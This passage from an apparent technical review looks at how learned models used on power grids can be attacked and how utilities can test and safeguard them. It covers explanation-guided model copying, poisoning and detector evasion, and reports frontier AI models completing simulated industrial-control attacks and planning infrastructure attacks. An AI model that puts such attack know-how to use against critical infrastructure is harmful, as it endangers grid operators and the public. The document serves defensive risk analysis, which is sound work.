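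Smart-meter readings can reveal people's habits, such as when they are away from home, so Stewart and colleagues recommend combining or anonymizing the readings where necessary. Removing names may not be enough, because a neighbour who knows when a family went on holiday could identify its readings from the low electricity use in those weeks. Adding together the readings of 50 homes hides one family's absence much better. The combined readings are still suitable for forecasting load, but not for a model that looks for electricity theft in a single home.

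### When explanations help an attacker

Engineers are more likely to trust a model if it shows which inputs led to its answer. The explanation may be a heat map over a photograph of an insulator, or a list of how much each measurement contributed. Sánchez and colleagues expect such explanations to become more common because European law requires transparency, and they warn that auditors and contractors may see them too.

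If an explanation of the linear model's answer lists the contribution of every sample, an attacker can divide each contribution by the sample's value and recover all 1,000 weights from one answer instead of 1,000, as long as no sample is zero. An explanation of a CNN's answer reveals less, because it applies only to similar inputs. Sánchez and colleagues nevertheless report that explanations helped them copy a model used to detect intruders in the traffic of Siemens industrial controllers.

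The poisoning of the power-quality CNN was also guided by explanations. It altered the 43 samples that two explanation methods both ranked among the most important quarter. Choosing samples this way made the attack less conspicuous, but noise in random samples caused almost four times as many of the targeted errors. Some other explanation-guided attacks were more conspicuous than this one and caused fewer targeted errors. One cut accuracy to 39% and caused only 141 of them.

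In another experiment, the team changed two of six features in a substation's network traffic to evade a detector. They tried all 15 pairs, and the pair that an explanation method had ranked highest was the most damaging. An attacker could easily try 15 pairs without that ranking, but a signal with 640 samples has 204,480 pairs. The team changed the features in a table of data and did not send working messages over a network.

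The dissertation also describes a device meant to make a camera-based model misread a control panel. The device uses a heat map to aim a low-power laser at the panel's indicator lights. Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed system might not produce such heat maps.

Hiding a model's explanations does not protect against someone who has its weights, because that person can calculate the explanations. It may slow down an outsider who can only send queries. A utility could therefore show full explanations to the engineers who review alarms, give auditors a selection from past cases, and omit explanations from any service that accepts outside queries.

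## When a wrong output becomes an outage or a fire

The argument that a vulnerable model endangers the grid has four premises:

1. *Access*: an adversary can reach the model, its training data or its inputs.
2. *Error*: the adversary can make the model give a wrong output.
3. *Action*: the wrong output changes what a person or a machine does.
4. *No safeguard*: nothing independent of the model stops the harm.

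An attack causes harm only if all four are true. Most attack experiments test whether an error is possible and simply assume access.

Suppose an adversary has a 1 in 20 chance of gaining access in a given year and, with access, a 90% chance of causing an error. The error changes an action half the time, and the safeguard fails 2% of the time. The chance of harm that year is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02, or about 1 in 2,200. If the password for the model also lets the adversary switch off the safeguard half the time, the chance rises to about 1 in 90.

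Attackers have targeted safeguards. Dragos' *MITRE ATT&CK for ICS* (2021) mentions a 2017 attack in Saudi Arabia on a safety instrumented system, the separate equipment that shuts down a plant when conditions become dangerous.

### A cracked insulator that the model misses

Attackers can reach inspection models more easily than models in most other grid uses, because inspection photographs usually go to an office computer or a vendor's server outside the control network. Inspection models also miss some cracks without any attack.

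The action premise is less obvious, because a missed crack leads to no action. The miss matters only if someone would have found the crack without the model. That is likely if the model replaced people who looked at every photograph, and less likely if hardly anyone looked before. Human review doesn't help much, because reviewers normally see only the photographs the model flagged.

Several safeguards don't depend on the model. A string of glass insulators can usually hold the wire after one of them breaks, and the next inspection may find the damage. If the string fails, a protective relay disconnects the line within a fraction of a second, and on a transmission grid the power can usually take another route. But the relay reacts only after the fault has begun, and by then an electric arc or a fallen wire may have ignited dry grass. In November 2018, a worn hook on an old PG&E transmission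 tower in California broke, and the live wire it held started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people.

In the earlier inspection example, a model with 95% recall missed 25 of 500 defects. If 2% of damaged insulators fail before the next inspection, those misses would lead to an average of 0.5 failures. An adversary who hid all 500 defects would raise the average to 10. The adversary couldn't choose which insulators failed, or when, so this attack would be of little use to someone who wants to black out a city on a particular night.

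### A fault in the wrong place

When a tree falls on a line, the relay trips the breaker, and a fault-location model can then estimate where the crew should look. The model works from relay recordings, so an attacker would need access to the substation's equipment or the server that collects the recordings. Even without an attack, the CNN that Oelhaf and colleagues tested would have been off by almost five kilometres on a 50-kilometre line.

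A wrong estimate of a fault's location normally prolongs an outage that has already started. If the estimate is 10 kilometres off and the crew searches on foot at 4 kilometres an hour, the repair starts two and a half hours late. With 8,000 customers affected, that delay adds 20,000 customer-hours without power. Customers' calls and conventional fault-location software can shorten the search. Stewart and colleagues point out that a wrong location for a fault in a buried cable can mean paying to dig in the wrong place.

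The harm can be much worse if software acts on the estimate. Some utilities have automatic switches that isolate the damaged section of a line and restore power to the rest. If the model picks the wrong section, the switches could isolate a healthy one and restore power to the damaged one before a crew has inspected it. A broken wire may be lying on the ground there. The relay should trip again, but a wire on dry soil sometimes draws too little current to trip it.

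### A false trip

An automatic controller can open a breaker before anyone has time to intervene, so a wrong output almost always becomes an action. Attackers also seem able to cause the error, since they often evaded the detectors beside simulated relays. Their access is more doubtful, because they have to get into the substation's communications and most substations have no learned model that trips lines. Such models are mostly still in research.

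One false trip on a transmission line usually causes no outage, because operators run the grid so that it can lose any single line. Suppose three parallel lines supply a region, and each can carry 100 megawatts but is carrying 60. If one trips, the other two carry 90 each. If a second trips, the last line has to carry 180. It overheats or its relay disconnects it, and the region loses all 180 megawatts.

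On a distribution grid, one line often feeds a whole neighbourhood, so a single false trip is enough to cause an outage. Operators can usually restore power quickly because nothing is broken. A controller that fails to trip the breaker during a real fault is more likely to start a fire, because current keeps flowing into the fault until a backup relay opens another breaker.

### Two copies of one model

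Operators can plan for the loss of one line at a time because unrelated equipment seldom fails at the same moment. That assumption is much weaker for copies of the same model.

Suppose a utility runs two models on photographs of 1,000 cracked insulators, and each model misses 5% of the cracks. If their errors are independent, both models miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the cracks, or about two or three. If the second model is a copy of the first, it misses the same 50 cracks and finds no additional ones.

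Two different models can miss mostly the same cracks. Suppose fog obscures 40 of 1,000 photographs of cracks and both models miss all 40, while each independently misses 10 of the other 960. Each model misses 5% of the cracks, and about 4% are missed by both. A second vendor's model therefore adds little when it receives the same foggy pictures. It may add little on clear days too, if both vendors started from the same pretrained weights. Photographing the line again on another day would help more than adding a second model.

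Shared errors are more dangerous in controllers. If each of 100 controllers has a 1% chance of wrongly disconnecting 10 megawatts during a disturbance, the average loss is 10 megawatts whether or not their errors are related. When the errors are independent, the chance that more than ten controllers err together is below 1 in 100 million. But if all 100 run the same model and receive the same unusual signal, there could be a 1% chance of losing 1,000 megawatts at once.

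Stewart and colleagues list synchronized responses that destabilize voltage or frequency among the operational risks of AI. They recommend using models with different designs, or keeping traditional controls as a backup. They also cite a RAND study which found that grid operators' decisions can conflict if some have AI assistance and others don't.

### When people stop checking

A person who reviews a model's output is a safeguard only if they would notice a mistake. Suppose a fault-location model is wrong 5% of the time and an attentive operator catches 90% of the errors, so 0.5% of all cases contain an uncaught error. The utility then buys a model that is wrong only 2% of the time. After months of good advice, the operator checks less carefully and catches only half the errors. Uncaught errors now occur in 1% of cases, double the earlier rate even though the model is more accurate.

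Those figures are invented, but the concern is common. Stewart and colleagues warn that over-reliance can reduce manual checks, so that failures stay hidden until they become critical. Operators may also lose the skill to do the job themselves or recognize a dangerous recommendation. In a report, NERC, the North American grid reliability organization, gives another reason for misplaced trust, that people often assume an AI system reasons the way they do. None of this establishes how often control-room staff accept wrong advice, which would matter more than any general warning.

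Manual operation may also be a weaker fallback than it sounds. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The survey wasn't specifically about learned models, but an operator who plans to turn off a faulty model and switch to manual operation should find out how long the staff could sustain it.

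Stewart and colleagues advise keeping people in the loop for high-impact actions. That is sensible for a decision to shut off power before a windstorm, which may take hours, but it can't work for a relay, because nobody can read and approve a trip in a twentieth of a second.

### What the laboratory ranking says about consequences

Stewart and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory based the consequence ranking mentioned earlier on nine criteria, including the size and length of an outage, possible loss of life, equipment damage, cost, and whether staff can still reason about the system. They used the same criteria to estimate the consequences of *not* using AI.

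| Use | If the AI fails or someone attacks it | If the utility doesn't use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Asset health and predictive maintenance | Lowest | Low |
| Fault location (in the right-hand column, fault detection more broadly) | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |

Both columns are expert judgement. Stewart and colleagues don't give weights for the criteria or derive the ranks from failure records, and they warn that a use ranked moderate at one utility may deserve a high rank at another.

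The order in the middle column is broadly right because it reflects how quickly an error leads to an action and how many people could stop it. But asset health's place at the bottom fits a typical miss better than the worst one. Most cracked insulators that a model misses will do no harm before the next inspection, but one above dry grass in a high wind could start a fire that burns down a town. A utility in California should probably rank this use higher than a utility in a wet climate does.

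Together, the two columns seem to support using AI for faults but not for autonomous control. The right-hand column is less convincing, though, because it mostly compares AI with people working by hand. For faults, Stewart and colleagues expect larger outages and slower restoration without AI because manual processes may not scale in a widespread emergency. But utilities already have conventional fault-location software, and the two-ended method in the tests by Oelhaf and colleagues was far more accurate than the CNN. For autonomous control, Stewart and colleagues argue that human reasoning alone can't keep up with an increasingly complex grid, but relays and voltage regulators already act without a person or a learned model.

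Stewart and colleagues are right that declining to use AI carries risk. A utility that can afford to photograph every tower but not to have people check every photo will miss cracks. The useful comparison is between the model and what the utility would actually do without it.

### How attackers have reached grids so far

The known attacks on grids used ordinary intrusion, which worked well enough that the attackers didn't need to fool a model. That is a good reason to doubt that an attack on a model is likely.

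In December 2015, intruders with stolen passwords took over operators' workstations at three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened breakers remotely. About 225,000 customers lost power, most of them for several hours. A year later, malware at a transmission substation near Kyiv used the grid's own communication protocols to send commands to breakers. The breakers carried them out, and part of the city lost power for about an hour.

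On 29 December 2025, attackers hit about 30 wind and solar installations and a combined heat and power plant in Poland. The plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team. Help Net Security's *Poland’s energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026) reports that the attackers got in through remote-login connections reachable from the internet. They intended to cause destruction but did not disrupt the generation or distribution of energy. In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that attackers had hit a second heat and power plant in December 2025. That attack involved a private mobile-data network, a route investigators hadn't seen before.

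The attackers in the Polish campaign may have made limited use of AI as a programming tool. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a language model is suspected of writing the core of LazyWiper, a program that overwrites files. The attackers used LazyWiper against a manufacturing company and different software at the energy sites.

Later cases follow the same pattern. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) relays a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant, without affecting the wider electricity supply. The type of plant and the devices involved are unknown. In attacks on US water systems around the same time, intruders changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution.

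The clearest example of a digital attack that started fires is from October 2026, when someone changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 supermarkets in France. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports fires, damaged equipment and food losses in the tens of millions of euros. France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The attackers didn't need to make a model produce a wrong output, because the controllers accepted the new settings.

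None of these accounts describes anyone manipulating a CNN or another learned model into producing a wrong output. This is good evidence that utilities should secure exposed remote logins before they work on adversarial training. An intruder who can already open a breaker gains little from making a model recommend opening it.

The lack of known attacks is weaker evidence about the future, because attackers couldn't have misled learned controllers that utilities hadn't installed. Some attacks on models would also be hard to recognize. Engineers investigate when breakers open by themselves, but when an inspection model misses a crack, they will probably attribute it to the model's ordinary error rate. Although this doesn't show that hidden attacks have happened, it is a reason to keep the original photographs and the model's outputs so that someone can check later.

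### Whether AI makes the break-in cheaper

The sceptic assumes that intrusion will stay as hard as it has been. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) explained that industrial systems are difficult targets because of their unusual structures and proprietary protocols, and suggested that machine learning could change this. The evidence for that suggestion is much stronger now than in 2020.

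The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests language models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

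In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that an early version of this Anthropic model completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, but failed on the industrial attack, Cooling Tower. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack in 3 of 10.

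Both industrial results are hard to interpret. The early version got stuck in the office-computer part of Cooling Tower, so its failure is little evidence of how well it handles industrial equipment. The later success was three completed runs out of ten attempts, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The ranges are also easier to attack than a real utility. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. At a real substation, a clumsy command might trip equipment and bring engineers to the site before the attacker was ready. AISI says its results don't show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

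Frenos, a company that sells industrial security, tested AI models only on planning attacks. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the ten unnamed models produced successful plans in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models did so in 18% to 32%. The models were given information about their targets. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* adds that some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have.

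Attackers are using AI tools with mixed success. In August 2026, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device involved in the attacks on water systems. In January, intruders at a Mexican water utility used Claude to find interfaces for monitoring equipment, but Yeni Şafak reports that they failed to get into the operational controls. IntelFusions describes an Iranian group that now runs its own gateway to several AI models. Researchers saw the group's servers communicating with infrastructure that hosts Claude, but they haven't confirmed any specific misuse or independently linked the group's infrastructure to the French fires.

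AI seems mainly to reduce the expertise an attacker needs. Attackers once had to obtain an industrial device or work through its manuals before they could exploit it, and experts told Sabin that AI shortens this step without changing how intrusions work. The security company Claroty used AI to reproduce about half a year of research on industrial refrigeration in 28 minutes, according to ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים*. That comparison overstates the speed-up, because an answer is easier to find again once it is known to exist, but even a tenth of the speed-up would matter to an attacker who is new to the equipment.

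More people are also gaining access to these abilities. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a vendor's supervision, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber skill. That gap gives little protection to a utility that replaces its control equipment every 15 years.

All this makes attackers more likely to gain access, the first requirement for attacking a model, and so raises the expected loss. But the same tools also help intruders who want to open breakers directly. If both kinds of attack become ten times as likely, the total risk grows tenfold and the model's share of it stays the same.

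That share could grow where attackers can reach the model more easily than the breaker. AISI's best results came from a simulated corporate network, which is more like the network where a utility keeps its inspection photographs than the one inside a substation. An intruder in the utility's corporate network could delete cracked insulators from the list of results without entering the control network, but would then have to wait for one of those insulators to fail.

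## Testing, proofs and safeguards for a deployed model

A utility can't keep out every intruder, and its model will make some mistakes even when no one attacks it. Before relying on the model, the utility needs to know how often it is likely to be wrong and what will catch its mistakes. Stewart and colleagues point out that there is no standardized way to test AI for safe use on the grid in every scenario, so each utility must gather its own evidence.

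### Lines and seasons the model hasn't met

A utility can avoid testing on familiar towers by keeping whole lines out of training. Holding back a season as well shows how the model copes with snow, low sun and bare trees. Suppose a model trained on summer photographs has the following recall:

| | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in the training set | 96% | 91% |
| New lines | 92% | 78% |

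Winter lowers recall by five points on familiar lines, and a new line lowers it by four points in summer. A utility that ran only those two tests might expect recall of about 87% on a new line in winter, but the real figure is 78%, perhaps because snow hides the few features that the old and new insulators share. The utility therefore also has to test the model on new lines in winter.

### Enough damaged parts

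A model that finds 48 of 50 cracked insulators has a measured recall of 96%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to over 99%. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, the model would have to find every defect in a test of 59, or miss no more than 9 in a test of 311. A model with a true recall of 98% has only a 30% chance of passing the smaller test but about a 90% chance of passing the larger one.

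These figures assume that each defect is independent evidence. Four photographs of one crack should count as one defect, and 311 defects from three lines are weaker evidence than 311 from thirty.

After installation, misses are hard to find with spot checks. In the earlier example of 100,000 photographs, the model missed 25 defects among the 97,535 photographs that raised no alarm. A random sample of 1,000 of those would have less than a one in four chance of containing a miss. An inspector would do better to check every photograph from a few randomly chosen lines. Checking 10,000 photographs at a minute each would take about 167 hours, and they would contain around 50 defects, enough for a rough estimate of recall.

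### Harder conditions and adapted attacks

In a stress test, software adds fog, blur or darkness to test photographs in small steps. If recall stays above 95% until the fog halves the contrast, then drops to 70%, the utility can use that level of fog as a limit for flying. But artificial fog may lack the water droplets and uneven light of real fog, so the test also needs some photographs taken in real fog. A stress test also covers only the conditions its designers thought to include.

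*Robustness and Vulnerability Measurement of Deep Learning Methods for Cyber Defense* (Martinsen, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes a measure called stability of prediction, which comes from research on recommendation systems. It is the share of predictions that a disturbance changes by less than a chosen amount, so it can be used for forecasts, where recall doesn't apply. If false temperatures change 3 of 100 load forecasts by 500 megawatts or more, the stability at 500 megawatts is 0.97.

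Stewart and colleagues recommend exposing a model to slightly corrupted or adversarial inputs during development. A serious test also requires attacks designed for the defended system. The tester should calculate changes that survive the filter if the defence cleans the input, or attack all the networks at once if the defence is a vote among several. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

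The tester should also combine the results for each input, counting the model as resistant only where every attack failed. Suppose one attack fools the model on 10 of 100 photographs and another on 12, with 4 in common. An adversary who can try both will succeed on 18, so the model resists on at most 82. Testing with the stronger attack alone would have given 88. The true number could be lower than 82, because other attacks might succeed where these two failed.

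### The device and its delays

A model that passes every test on a server may still fail inside a relay. In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, engineers connect the real device to a simulator that calculates the grid's voltages and currents in real time. If the device trips, the simulator opens the simulated breaker and calculates what happens next. This can expose late measurements, lost messages or a processor that slows down as it heats up. A model may run in only 2 milliseconds while measurement and communication take another 30. Stewart and colleagues give the example of a battery controller that should respond within one second but gets its data after five.

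The test is only as realistic as the simulated grid. Stewart and colleagues write that simulation inaccuracies can add up to around 10%. A controller that keeps a simulated line 3% below its limit might therefore overload a real one. They recommend combining simulation with gradual field trials.

### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training tries to make a model harder to fool, but it doesn't show how far it has succeeded. Martinsen and colleagues write its objective as

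min over w of the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; w) ].

Here x is a training input, y is its correct label, w is the weights and L is the error. Δ is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make, such as changes of at most 0.01 to any voltage sample. For each example, the inner step searches for the change δ that causes the largest error. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. If the search takes ten gradient calculations, each training step needs about eleven instead of one. The search is approximate, so it may miss the worst change.

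Adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy because it discourages the network from using small but informative details. Suppose a network can recognize a fault either by a voltage drop of 0.10, which is right 90% of the time, or by a ripple of 0.01, which is right 98% of the time. Normal training would favour the ripple. An attacker who can change any sample by 0.02 could erase or fake the ripple, so adversarial training pushes the network towards the voltage drop, and its ordinary accuracy falls towards 90%. A similar effect may explain why Tian and colleagues' power-quality network lost so much ordinary accuracy when they retrained it.

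The objective does not protect against changes outside Δ. A network trained on changes of 0.01 may fail when an attacker changes 20 samples by 0.05, or shifts the whole signal in time. Even inside Δ, a better search may find changes that fool the network, as DeepFool did with the network Song and colleagues trained.

Martinsen and colleagues also warn that adversarial training often fails to protect against natural variation. They describe an alternative by Robey and colleagues, who first train a model to alter the conditions in an image, such as by adding snow to a clear scene. They then train the classifier on the altered images that it classifies worst. Robey and colleagues reported large improvements, even under conditions harsher than those in training. A utility could use this method for winter inspections, but it would first need snowy photographs, and the classifier could still fail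 in fog.

### Proving that an answer can't change

*Certified robustness* is a mathematical guarantee that no input change up to a stated size alters a model's output. Unlike an attack test, it covers every such change, including those nobody has tried.

A very small network shows how such a proof works. Its input d is the depth of a voltage dip. One unit calculates ReLU(d − 0.35) and another ReLU(d − 0.45). The network subtracts the second result from the first, adds 0.02, and reports a dip if the output is above zero. The measured depth is 0.40, and an attacker can change it by up to 0.10, so d could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.50.

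The method that needs the least computation calculates a range for each unit separately. The first unit's result lies between 0 and 0.15, and the second's between 0 and 0.05. The lowest output these ranges allow is therefore 0 − 0.05 + 0.02 = −0.03. This is below zero, so the method can't prove that the network will always report the dip. But an output of −0.03 can't occur, because it combines the first unit's lowest value, which needs a shallow dip, with the second unit's highest value, which needs a deep one.

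An exact method considers separately whether each ReLU is on or off:

| Depth d | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.35 | Off | Off | 0.02 |
| 0.35 to 0.45 | On | Off | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | On | On | 0.12 |

The output is never below 0.02, so no permitted change can hide the dip. But the number of combinations to check can double with every extra ReLU.

A compromise is to bound each unit with a straight line instead of a fixed number. Over this range, the first unit's result is never below 0.25·(d − 0.35), and the second's is never above 0.25·(d − 0.30). Subtracting the second line from the first cancels d and leaves −0.0125. Adding 0.02 gives 0.0075, which is positive, so the proof succeeds without examining separate cases. Other slopes for the first line would have failed, so modern verifiers search for slopes that work.

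### From nine buses to 162

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) applied the exact method to networks that classify simulated grids as safe or unsafe. The networks took as input the power output of generators and wind farms and, on the smaller grid, one varying load. A grid counted as safe if no line or generator would exceed its limits, even after the loss of any one of a chosen set of lines.

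One way to verify a network is to give each ReLU an extra variable, equal to 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The network can then be written as linear equations and inequalities, which form a *mixed-integer program*. For an operating point that the network labels safe, a solver looks for the permitted change that most reduces the "safe" score relative to the "unsafe" score. If the "safe" score is still higher after that change, no permitted change can alter the label. The same method can find the largest region in which the label never changes. An operator could learn, for example, that the network labels every state safe when one generator produces 50 to 100 megawatts and another produces 30 to 80.

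| | 9-bus grid | 162-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 4 | 17 |
| ReLUs | 150 | 400 |
| Accuracy with all weights | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy with 80% of weights set to zero | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| Time for one proof with all weights | 473 seconds | No answer after 50 minutes |
| Time for one proof with 80% of weights set to zero | 2.1 seconds | 22 seconds |

Removing most of the weights and retraining made proofs practical and hardly affected accuracy. But a proof that the label stays the same doesn't show that the label is right. On the 162-bus grid, one calculation started from no generation and found the smallest change in the inputs at which the network classified a state as safe. That change was 65.2% of the inputs' range, while the true grid had no safe state until 66.2%. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis consider the two figures reasonably close, but because the network's threshold is the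 lower one, it labels at least one unsafe state as safe.

A classifier whose label never changes can also be faulty. On a third grid, with 14 buses, a classifier that always answered "unsafe" would have been 99.0% accurate, and no attack could have changed its answer. Near a real safety limit, a small change in generation can make a safe grid unsafe, and the label should change too. So when the solver found an input that switched the label, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used a conventional calculation to check whether the new label was wrong.

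On the 9-bus grid, adding 1,152 of the misclassified examples to the training data reduced the error rate on ordinary test cases from 2.2% to 0.5%. It also reduced the share of test cases that an attacker could push into a wrong label with changes of up to 10%, from 2.9% to 0.9%.

### How far proofs reach now

The networks in those experiments were fully connected. The method also works for a CNN, since convolution is linear, but size is a problem. A single layer of 64 filters on a 224 by 224 pixel image has 3.2 million ReLUs, compared with 400 in the larger grid network. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues put the limit of exact methods at about 100,000 units.

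Verifiers have improved since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool α,β-CROWN won the competition. It uses straight-line bounds and splits ReLUs into on and off cases only where the bounds are too loose. It runs on graphics cards and can handle convolution and transformers. The benchmarks included a 16-layer image CNN and a vision transformer. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

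The competition's rules allowed at most 3.6 minutes per case for a benchmark of 100 cases. At that pace, one machine would need 250 days to attempt proofs for 100,000 inspection photographs. The rules deducted 150 points for a wrong result and awarded 10 for a correct one, because a verifier is software and can have bugs. Proofs also commonly assume exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its numbers. For inputs very close to the boundary between two answers, rounding can change the result.

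Grid applications have grown too. *Optimal power flow* is the calculation that finds the cheapest way to run generators within the grid's limits. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained networks to imitate it on grids of 57 to 793 buses. They added the worst possible violation of each limit to the training error, so the networks learned to avoid it. One design predicts the voltage at every bus. This makes proofs easier because the current in a line depends only on the voltages at its two ends, so the verifier can ignore the other outputs when it checks that line.

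Giraud and colleagues report the first complete verification of all operating limits for networks of this size. "Verification" here means calculating a guaranteed bound on the worst violation, which may be small but not zero. The predicted voltages also don't match demand exactly. The team accepts a total mismatch of up to 1%, or 100 megawatts on a grid supplying 10,000 megawatts. Errors at individual buses can cancel out in that total.

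*Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) uses the same verifier, α,β-CROWN, to choose generator settings that should keep the power system stable when renewable output and demand vary. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to use the verifier to check, for example, which states a neural controller can reach.

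There is no comparable result for inspection, and faster computers alone wouldn't produce one, because nobody can define "cracked" mathematically the way engineers can write a line's current limit as an inequality. A verifier can prove that small pixel changes won't alter the network's answer for one photograph, but not that the answer is right or how the network will behave on future photographs.

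### A guarantee from random noise

*Randomized smoothing* gives a guarantee without examining the network's units, so it works on networks of any size. It adds different random noise to many copies of an input and returns the answer that the network gives most often.

For a model with two classes, let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each sample and p the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that this answer can't change if the norm of the attacker's change is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. If σ is 0.05 and p is at least 0.98, the certified radius is 0.05 × Φ⁻¹(0.98) = 0.05 × 2.054, or about 0.103.

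The noisy copies form a cloud around the original input, and changing the input moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is flat and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards it. If 98% of the cloud is on the correct side, the boundary is 2.054 standard deviations from the centre, so the attacker has to move the centre that far to change the majority.

The guarantee depends on the norm of the change, which combines the changes to all the samples. Changing one sample by 0.10 gives a norm of 0.10, which is within the radius. Changing each of 1,000 samples by 0.01, as in the earlier linear example, gives a norm of 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.316, which the certificate doesn't cover. If all 1,000 samples change by the same amount, the certificate covers the attack only when each change is below about 0.003.

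Testing more noisy copies would help only a little. If the network gave the same answer on every copy, the radius would be about 0.12 with 1,000 copies and about 0.19 with 100,000, both at 99.9% confidence. Increasing the noise to 0.154 would give a certified radius of 0.316 at the same p, but would make a small dip harder for the network to recognize.

Cohen and colleagues found a large loss of accuracy when they tested the method in 2019 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. For a radius of 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the model classified 67% of ordinary pictures correctly, and 49% were both correct and certified. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 44% and 12%. A printed sticker changes a picture by far more than either radius. For example, a sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.5 makes a change with a norm of about 43.

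### Safeguards around the model

Neither tests nor proofs can rule out every error, so a utility also needs safeguards that work while the model is in use, although each of these safeguards can fail too.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Physics check | An answer that breaks a known limit | A wrong answer is physically possible |
| Uncertainty estimate | An input on which several networks disagree | All the networks make the same mistake |
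| Unfamiliar-input detector | A picture unlike the training data | An altered picture looks familiar to the detector |
| Different sensors | An error in one kind of measurement | Fog or an intruder affects both sensors |
| Log of inputs, outputs and model versions | The cause of an error, afterwards | Nobody reads it, or an intruder edits it |
| Shadow operation | Common errors, before anyone acts on them | The rare event doesn't occur during the trial |
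| Human approval | An error that a person would recognize | The person approves out of habit or has no time |
| Conventional fallback | A failed or suspect model | The old system or its staff are no longer ready |

Physics checks work better on measurements than on photographs. Stewart and colleagues suggest a simple rule-based checker that blocks any AI recommendation that would break a grid constraint. They add that a utility could relax such checks as it comes to trust the model, but this seems unwise if the model controls equipment. Years of good answers in ordinary conditions provide little evidence of how the model will behave in the unusual conditions the check is meant for, and checking one inequality takes almost no computation.

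A detector that rejects unfamiliar photographs may create a lot of extra work for human reviewers. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 photographs are foggy, and the detector rejects 90% of the foggy ones and 2% of the clear ones. Reviewers then get 900 foggy photographs and 1,980 clear ones, which take 48 hours to check at a minute each, and 100 foggy photographs still reach the model. If half the photographs are foggy the following month, reviewers get 46,000. The utility has to decide beforehand whether it would hire more reviewers or fly again to retake the photographs.

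Song and colleagues' group of networks raises an alarm when its members disagree, but it also gives a majority answer, which can be right even when an attack has misled some of them. For a decision due within seconds, this answer may be more useful than waiting for an expert, though it doesn't help if most of the networks are wrong.

Stewart and colleagues recommend starting in *shadow mode*, in which the model runs for some months alongside the people who make the decisions but doesn't affect what they decide. Next, people would approve each recommendation, and only later would the model act alone. Their example of a success criterion is that recommendations prove correct 99% of the time. When defects are rare, a model that never raised an alarm could meet this criterion, so the utility should set separate limits for misses and false alarms. It should also count the relevant events in the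 trial. If a fault occurs twice a year on average, a six-month trial has a 37% chance of including none.

Human approval needs testing as well. The utility can add photographs of known defects to the reviewers' queue and measure the share they confirm. If that share falls from 98% to 85%, the reviewers may have become careless, or the queue may be too long.

For failures of the model itself, Stewart and colleagues recommend a manual override and a return to human control or conservative rules whenever an output is out of bounds or the model's confidence is low. Some utilities also use a "watchdog", a separate program that monitors input quality and processing time. It can detect a frozen model or a missing sensor, but not a wrong answer that the model gives on time and with high confidence. An attacker may also trigger the fallback by sending strange inputs until the system switches the model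 off. The conventional fallback system therefore has to be good enough to run for days, and staff have to practise using it.

### An assurance case for line inspection

An *assurance case* sets out a claim about a system, the evidence for it, the assumptions behind it and the remaining risk. In the following example, a hypothetical utility uses a CNN to find damaged insulators. The main claim is narrow: "On our existing high-voltage lines, in clear weather, the model and reviewers together will find at least 90% of the damaged insulators visible in drone photographs."

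| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model flags at least 95% of the damage | It missed 8 of 311 damaged insulators on lines kept out of training, in summer and winter | The inspectors' labels are right; the test lines resemble the rest | Up to 25 misses per 500 defects; more with a new insulator design |
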